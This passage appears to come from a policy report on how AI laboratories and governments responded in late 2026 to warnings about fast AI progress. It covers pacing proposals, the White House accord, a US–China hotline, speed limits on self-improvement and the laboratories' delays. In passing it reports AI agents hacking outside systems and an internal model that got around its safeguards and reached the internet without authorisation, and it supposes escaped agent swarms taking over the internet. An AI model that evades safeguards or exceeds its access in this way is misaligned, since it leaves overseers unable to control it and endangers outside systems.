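Others supported that last point. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had recently published an essay warning that AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control. According to Mowshowitz, Ball admitted that he had held back before then. An OpenAI employee who posts as "vie" said Pachocki's attitude had always been common inside the company but had not shown in its public communications. If insiders usually say less than they believe, they probably weren't exaggerating for effect in September. Their predictions could still be wrong, since people who work together can share the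 same mistake.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger admitted the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

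Hubinger's reply is unusually good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, because it could only make the company look less prepared than its customers and future shareholders might hope. It is weaker evidence of why Anthropic keeps going. Coxon blamed the race with OpenAI, but someone who thinks a company is behaving recklessly may blame competition for a choice its leaders made.

### Amodei's plan

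On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two things had changed his mind about how much caution the risks required.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR's later measurements at Anthropic support the claim that progress sped up, but put the change in October 2025 and leave the cause less certain.

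The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei argued that a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he thought every frontier laboratory should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

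His plan has three steps, which laboratories and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier laboratory gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Banks sometimes have supervisors embedded among their staff in the same way.
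2. Frontier laboratories in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. This was a small commitment, as METR staff had already been studying the company's research from inside for a month. The second step includes limits on the pace of progress, which Anthropic did not promise to adopt alone. In February it had dropped its general promise to pause, arguing that a careful developer would fall behind, and the September plan follows the same reasoning.

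Amodei also explained that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at that point could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models had become "an almost endless gold mine" of information about how to build AI well and what goes wrong. He believed even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

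This is a good argument about alignment research, because researchers learn more from a model that misbehaves than from speculation about one that might. It is weaker as an argument about everything else. Amodei says more time would also let the public deliberate about how to use AI, and lawmakers and inspectors could have used extra time in 2023 too. A company could also use the argument to keep postponing a slowdown, because a model close to being dangerous will always teach researchers more than a weaker one. Someone who accepts his reasoning still has to decide how close is too close, and the faster AI improves, the more serious a mistake would be.

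### The rivals agree

Sam Altman replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, in a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*. He said the subject had dominated recent discussions at OpenAI. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". He accepted the first of Amodei's steps and the general aim, but did not commit OpenAI to any particular pace.

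Leaders at Google and xAI also agreed within a day of Amodei's essay, according to Martin. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, had given a more qualified version of the idea in a comment on the July statement. Sekhon wanted to capture the benefits of "the coming intelligence explosion" and thought this would require tools to "pace the frontier of the riskiest capabilities before we need them". A company could do that by slowing its work on cyberattacks while continuing most other research at full speed.

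Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also responded favourably. His support is hard to interpret because he had also signed the 2023 letter, the same month he founded xAI.

### The argument about China

The Trump administration had already rejected a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on September 8 that the United States couldn't stop "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Curi and colleagues. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". President Trump had raised a similar worry about competitiveness in May, when he withdrew his order on frontier models.

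Bessent's argument applies only to a pause by the United States alone, but the employees had asked for an international effort, and Amodei's third step is an agreement with governments such as China's. To rule those out, Bessent would need to show that China would refuse or cheat, which is hard to know without making an offer. His second remark also doesn't account for the possibility of losing control of an American system, which could hurt the United States as badly as losing the race. His own government had approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China nine months earlier, which it was unlikely to do if nothing else mattered.

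Amodei shares part of Bessent's view. He warns that democracies that don't build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers, and he wants pacing to preserve the American lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees little reason to assume the United States would still control it. In 2024, Katzke and Futerman made a similar objection to racing.

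Some Chinese commentators saw the calls for restraint as a way to keep China behind. An article on a Chinese technology site, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), whose title means roughly "We must not be scared by Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes", criticised Pachocki's essay on September 9. It made these main points:

- A slowdown is an unequal brake, because a country that is catching up and slows down will never catch up.
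- Third-party audits and mandatory standards would turn the American companies' position in the industry into law.
- Pachocki argues both that OpenAI must build powerful AI quickly for defence and that everyone should slow down, and only the first half will ever happen.
- His plan to solve alignment with an automated researcher relies on a system that OpenAI admits it can't fully understand.

The author wanted China to keep its own pace and treat safety as a capability to build rather than a brake. The author also cited a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes, and suggested that China use the delay this opposition was causing.

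The complaint about unequal brakes has some merit. Suppose an American laboratory is eight months ahead of a Chinese one and both agree to work at half speed. The gap in ability stays the same, but the Chinese laboratory needs 16 months to reach its rival's current level. However, if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the leader's advantage may grow, and a shared limit could then leave the follower closer than a race would. China's interest in an agreement therefore depends partly on how fast its leaders expect AI to improve. One commentary shows how American warnings can sound to people in China, which would have to join any agreement, but it isn't evidence of what China's leaders think.

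### Who might gain from a slower race

American critics also doubted the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The company had made a profit two quarters in a row, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion, about as much as the US economy produces in a year. A limit on progress could help such a company keep its lead.

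Karpf therefore asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei had called on governments to require embedded evaluators, and the other steps in his plan also need governments. But in mid-September the plan consisted only of voluntary commitments by companies, which they could withdraw as they had withdrawn earlier promises.

The laboratories may also have had a simpler, commercial reason to slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If he is right, a shared slowdown would let every laboratory cut costs without falling behind its rivals, which could benefit the companies whether or not it benefited the public.

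These suspicions fit some of the companies better than others. The leader gains most if every company keeps its current position, so Anthropic's support for pacing needs the most scrutiny. A company that is behind should want the chance to catch up, yet xAI agreed as well. Either its leaders were worried enough to accept a worse competitive position, or they didn't expect to be held to what they said.

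Alex Bores, the New York legislator, wrote that technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" and trade associations to do the opposite, Curi and colleagues reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to the network that had campaigned against Bores. OpenAI had also objected in June to lasting government control over its releases, ten weeks before its chief scientist called for mandatory standards. A company can want a permanent, predictable law and still dislike an improvised process, but it would then have reason to stop its leaders' money from going to opponents of such laws.

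### What investors made of it

Shares in AI companies fell in the week after Amodei's essay. Martin links the fall to talk of a slowdown and describes the market's reaction as a strong incentive against restraint, even for executives who sincerely believe in slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion. At that size, a 1% fall in the share price costs shareholders at least $10 billion, and the executives and researchers who would have to slow down often own shares.

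The fall suggests that at least some investors took the statements seriously, since investors who thought the warnings were marketing would have had little reason to sell. But it doesn't show how much a slowdown would cost. Some may have sold because they had become more worried about accidents and lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI were also not yet publicly traded, so the fall was in the shares of companies such as chipmakers, which sell to the laboratories and would lose orders in a slower race. The laboratories themselves might lose less, because they would also spend less.

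The government has its own reasons to worry about a fall. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US output the following year, so a decision that hurt these companies would probably affect the whole economy.

Altman said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. The delay means waiting longer for money that could buy chips, so it is better evidence of concern than a post agreeing with Amodei. It isn't conclusive, because investors would have asked difficult questions about the Hugging Face incident anyway, and OpenAI could wait without slowing its research.

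### How much to believe

Developers who say they can't stop alone are making the strongest claim about incentives, and they are well placed to know whether it is true. It is also convenient for them to believe, because it lets a company continue while making somebody else responsible for the decision to stop. Warning that a product might be powerful enough to end the world can also make it sound worth buying.

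The companies' behaviour in these weeks doesn't show whether their warnings were sincere. OpenAI released a model, warned that the field was moving too fast and revealed a more powerful model, all within six days. A cynical company would do this, but so would a frightened one. In the University of Chicago's model of competition, firms keep racing towards something they expect to hurt them because a rival would build it anyway.

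The warnings changed some minds outside the laboratories. Mowshowitz quotes Seth Lazar, a philosopher and previously a prominent sceptic, as saying that the evidence since GPT-4 had repeatedly shown that he was wrong and that those who worried about losing control of AI were right. Lazar still doubted that AI would cause human extinction. Mowshowitz welcomed Pachocki's essay but agreed with a commenter that the laboratories were doing the "very bare minimums" on slowing down, regulation and outside audits.

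A made-up example shows how little these statements should change a rival laboratory's plans. Suppose the laboratory starts with an even chance that its competitor would slow down if others did. A competitor that would slow down signs a public statement 90% of the time, and one that intends to keep racing signs 60% of the time, because signing is easy and looks responsible. Seeing the signature raises the laboratory's estimate from 50% to 60%. In a stag hunt where it needs to be 75% sure before waiting, it would still release early.

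Embedded evaluators could make a much larger difference. If they vouched for 90% of the laboratories that had slowed down and only 10% of those that hadn't, a favorable report would raise the estimate from 60% to about 93%, and the laboratory should wait. This only works if the evaluators are free to report what they find. But Anthropic later redacted most of what METR considered most informative.

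## Mid-September to December 2026: what governments and laboratories did about the pace

The laboratories that called for pacing in September wanted the government's help. Officials in Washington called pacing a hoax, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Over the next eleven weeks, the Trump administration still got six companies to sign a safety agreement and agreed with Beijing on a channel for discussing AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also held back some of their own work.

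### The White House accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord's name is misleading because Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord covers today's frontier models as well as AI that far exceeds the best humans.

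Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
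3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord governs safeguards and sets no limit on speed. A company could double its training runs, release a model every week and hand all its research to AI without breaking the accord, as long as the four layers were in place. A board might decide to delay a model after reading an auditor's report, but the signatories did not agree on a level of risk that would require a delay.

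There is no penalty for breaking the accord either. Trump told reporters it was "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Newsweek objected that morality was perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms, in a commentary summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). Karpf had asked in mid-September whether the industry should police itself. Trump later praised its "tremendous self-policing", Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Vice President Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

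The signatories left open the possibility of making the terms law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

A promise without penalties can still have some force. A company that falsely told its shareholders it had an independent auditor could face a lawsuit for fraud, whatever the accord's legal status. The risk of a lawsuit deters lying about the audit but doesn't ensure that the audit is good.

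Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that sells such audits, has examined that problem more closely than other critics. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its controls and then assess them. It could also agree to examine only a few risks, and customers might take its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships, publish their methods and submit to outside review, with accreditation where appropriate. Schellman is an accredited assessor and would gain from such rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

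On December 3, White House officials met the six companies and set deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives December 31, 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal team, hiring the outside auditor and announcing a process for putting internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. None of these deadlines had passed by December 5. The dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask a company in January who its auditor is. Desai's objection still stands, since a company can meet every deadline with a weak auditor.

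### A channel to Beijing

Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington the week before the companies signed. The agenda included AI safeguards, trade and the war in Iran, according to WPLG's *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with China's Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). The two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, and to call the technology "super intelligence". Amodei describes the channel as an incident reporting hotline and refers readers to the White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

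If a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take this for an attack and retaliate. With a hotline, Washington could explain what happened and help stop the agents. A hotline is useful at any speed of development, but it includes no inspections or limits, so it does not directly slow the race.

Telling each other about AI accidents might help governments indirectly. In RAND's model, two countries can restrain each other only if both think they would lose more from a catastrophe than they could gain by accelerating. Governments that share accident reports may come to similar views of the danger. But they also have reasons to keep quiet, because a report of an escaped model reveals how capable the model is and how poorly its developer guarded it.

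Treasury Secretary Bessent had argued earlier that month that China would not pause. The agreement shows that Beijing was willing to discuss AI accidents at the highest level, which is some evidence that it cares about more than winning. Whether it would accept a slowdown is still unknown.

### What Amodei asked lawmakers for

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive returned to the three-step plan he had published in September, this time with five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, sets out the details. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

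- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess each frontier model when it began training it or using it internally, as well as before release. It would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run, following a defined procedure.
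- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with employee-like access would check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** An agency would block the training or deployment of models that crossed thresholds of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

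These proposals go well beyond the law Amodei had asked for in June, because they would give regulators power over training and internal use as well as releases. Parekh says this comes close to requiring a licence to train, which the government could refuse even without an imminent danger.

Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, which conflicts with Trump's attempts to override state AI laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. It would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

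Hours after Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. The essay calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they proved their safeguards. It also praises competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Parekh notes that it contains no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. It therefore does not solve the September problem. If each laboratory would slow down only with some assurance about the others, a limit that nobody enforces gives it little reason to start.

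### How to define a speed limit and check it

Anthropic is already trying out a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use that model for safety and security work but not for research meant to make future models more capable.

If each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one did, a 14-day wait loses them 2.3 days, because the work they do in that time would have taken 11.7 days with the new model. A 90-day wait loses them 15 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the losses are 7 days and 45 days. The rule therefore delays researchers only slightly when AI helps them a little and much more when it helps them a lot, which is sensible for a limit on self-improvement.

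The wait also sets a minimum length for the cycle, which keeps getting shorter in the simplest models of an intelligence explosion. If a model can't help build its successor until it is 14 days old, there can be at most 26 rounds in a year, or four with a 90-day wait.

The hard part is deciding when the wait applies. Suppose a law covers any model that scores at least 5 points higher than the last one on some index. A laboratory could train three models, each 4 points better than the last, and advance 12 points without waiting. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing every new model with the best one that had already completed its wait. They would also have to define what counts as improving capabilities. If a model working on security finds a fault in the training software, and training then runs faster, it has both improved security and advanced capabilities.

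Checking compliance would require access to a company's internal records, such as logs an evaluator could read to see which model each employee and agent used, and for what project. Satellite images and electricity bills can reveal a large data centre, but not which model is running inside it. The speed limit therefore depends on the embedded evaluators, and works only if they can report a breach without the company's permission.

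In September Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. By November he preferred capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. Kaplan's finding that better algorithms have driven most recent progress is another reason to prefer them, since a fixed cap on computing power would allow more capable models every year. But inspectors can count chips, while a capability threshold depends on tests, which can mislead, as Epoch AI found when it compared benchmark scores with real work. Altman and Brockman's idea of a limit relative to people has a further difficulty, because by late 2026 AI was far ahead of people at some kinds of mathematics and behind them at judging which research results mattered.

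MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the research institute co-founded by Yudkowsky, shows how much more oversight a treaty based on chips would need. The treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a threshold low enough to include a small company but not most households. An international body would track chips, evaluate models and restrict some research. Surprise inspections would need the unanimous agreement of a council that initially consisted of the United States and China, so a country that was cheating could presumably block an inspection of itself. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence for now rather than pace its development, so its treaty is stricter than anything Amodei proposed. Many agreements are possible between that treaty and a telephone line, but no government has yet publicly offered one in enough detail to test.

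### What rivals may agree on without a law

Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. American competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to produce less as illegal without asking why they made it. An agreement among three laboratories to release no new model before June would closely resemble such a deal.

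A good motive may not protect laboratories that agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that companies can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress could decide otherwise. Laboratories that said they had to stop racing because racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

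Laboratories have more room to agree on safety standards. Courts generally weigh the benefits of a shared standard against the harm to competition, so a common test for biological risks is much safer legally than a common release date. The accord, under which the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, is closer to an agreement on a common test. Any company can slow down on its own, publish its reasons and hope that others follow, and competitors can jointly ask Congress for a law.

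The administration could tell the laboratories that it doesn't intend to prosecute them for agreeing to wait, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue. A law requiring everyone to wait would therefore be more reliable than a private deal. It would also prevent companies that don't want to slow down from using legal risk as an excuse.

### What the companies did

All three leading laboratories kept releasing models after the September statements. By mid-November OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in October, and its Gemini 4 models were among the strongest available by December. In November Anthropic announced two new models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Basu reports that on the day of the White House signing, OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent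 and independent. During Altman's speech, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Ordinary caution after that failure could explain the delay. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so a pause in training may have set it back less than usual.

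Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports Amodei saying that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The company also postponed full internal use of a frontier model and paused general releases of new ones until it had better filters against misuse. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. Anthropic says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, but that figure means little unless we know how serious they were.

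Six weeks is a substantial sacrifice if, as Amodei says, American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic had just released two models that it could keep selling, and its researchers could continue developing new training methods. Amodei also calls the measures experiments, which leaves the company free to end them.

The length of the waiting period may be the most revealing detail. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days, and his company, Anthropic, waits 14. By his figures, Anthropic will wait alone for between a sixth and a quarter of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. The theory of collective action problems predicts this kind of gap, but there are rarely numbers for it. However, Anthropic chose both figures and may just want to try a short wait first.

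### Money from investors

Anthropic went ahead with its share offering in November and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). In a leaked prospectus, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The warning is weak evidence of what its executives believe, because companies list every serious risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. The offering also gave Anthropic many new shareholders who may want it to grow quickly.

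OpenAI postponed its own public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words. That month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Since it could raise money for chips without going public, it gave up less by postponing than it might seem. Staying private may still make it easier to delay a model, because there is no daily share price to worry about.

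Investors had sold AI shares after Amodei's September essay, and the sell-off looked like a strong reason for executives not to slow down. But when Anthropic announced its delay on November 30, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85. The rise may have had other causes, but it weakens the argument that investors will always punish restraint.

### Findings the laboratories kept back

By the beginning of December, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). At their December 3 meeting, officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the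 discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The companies replied on December 5 in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) that slowing the research would be a mistake, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

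The statement shows that close rivals can act together within days when the danger is specific and both would be blamed for it. It is much less relevant to the general pace of AI, because each company kept doing the research and gave up only the chance to publish it.

### Who can check

| Commitment | Date | Action so far | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal teams and outside auditors under the accord | Due December 31, 2026 | Six companies agreed to the deadline | The auditors, whom the companies choose |
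| Board reviews under the accord | Target of January 31, 2027 | Not yet due | Each company's directors |
| US and China incident hotline | Agreed in September | Both leaders agreed to set it up | The two governments |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Promised September 12 | Anthropic has begun working with evaluators; in November METR published a study that it had started there in August, before the promise | METR, though Anthropic can redact its reports |
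| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised September 12 | Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic | The evaluators, once they have access |
| OpenAI's delay in training its strongest models | September | OpenAI has acknowledged the delay | Mainly OpenAI |
| OpenAI's postponed share offering | September | OpenAI is still private | Anyone |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Announced November 30 | An experiment that Anthropic may extend | Evaluators with access to usage logs |
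| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | November to January or later | Under way | Evaluators and staff |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Announced November 30 | Under way | Anyone |
| Restricted cryptography findings | Announced December 5 | Both companies say they have limited access | The companies, and officials they have briefed |

The commitments that anyone can check concern products and shares. Commitments about the speed of research matter most for the race, but they are visible mainly to the companies and their evaluators. Rivals can't pause in response to a pause they can't see, so these commitments currently do the least to reassure them.

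### Whether progress slowed

No published measurement shows a slowdown. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until October 2025. But METR finished its work at Anthropic in October 2026, before the pretraining delay and the waiting period began, so its result can't show whether either is having an effect.

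The effect may also be too small to see. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, so even if Anthropic had led the field and stopped all progress for six weeks, that score would be only about 1.6 points lower. The real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic delayed one stage of training and kept working on others. METR's estimate of the company's speedup is far too imprecise to show a change of that size.

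The delay will be easier to judge in 2027. A large training run can take three months or more, so a model that Anthropic starts in January is unlikely to be ready before April. Evaluators could then compare the model's schedule with the original plan to see whether the company made up the lost time. By then it will also be clear whether Anthropic has lengthened its 14-day wait towards the 60 days it wants for everyone, and whether OpenAI, Google or xAI has adopted any wait.
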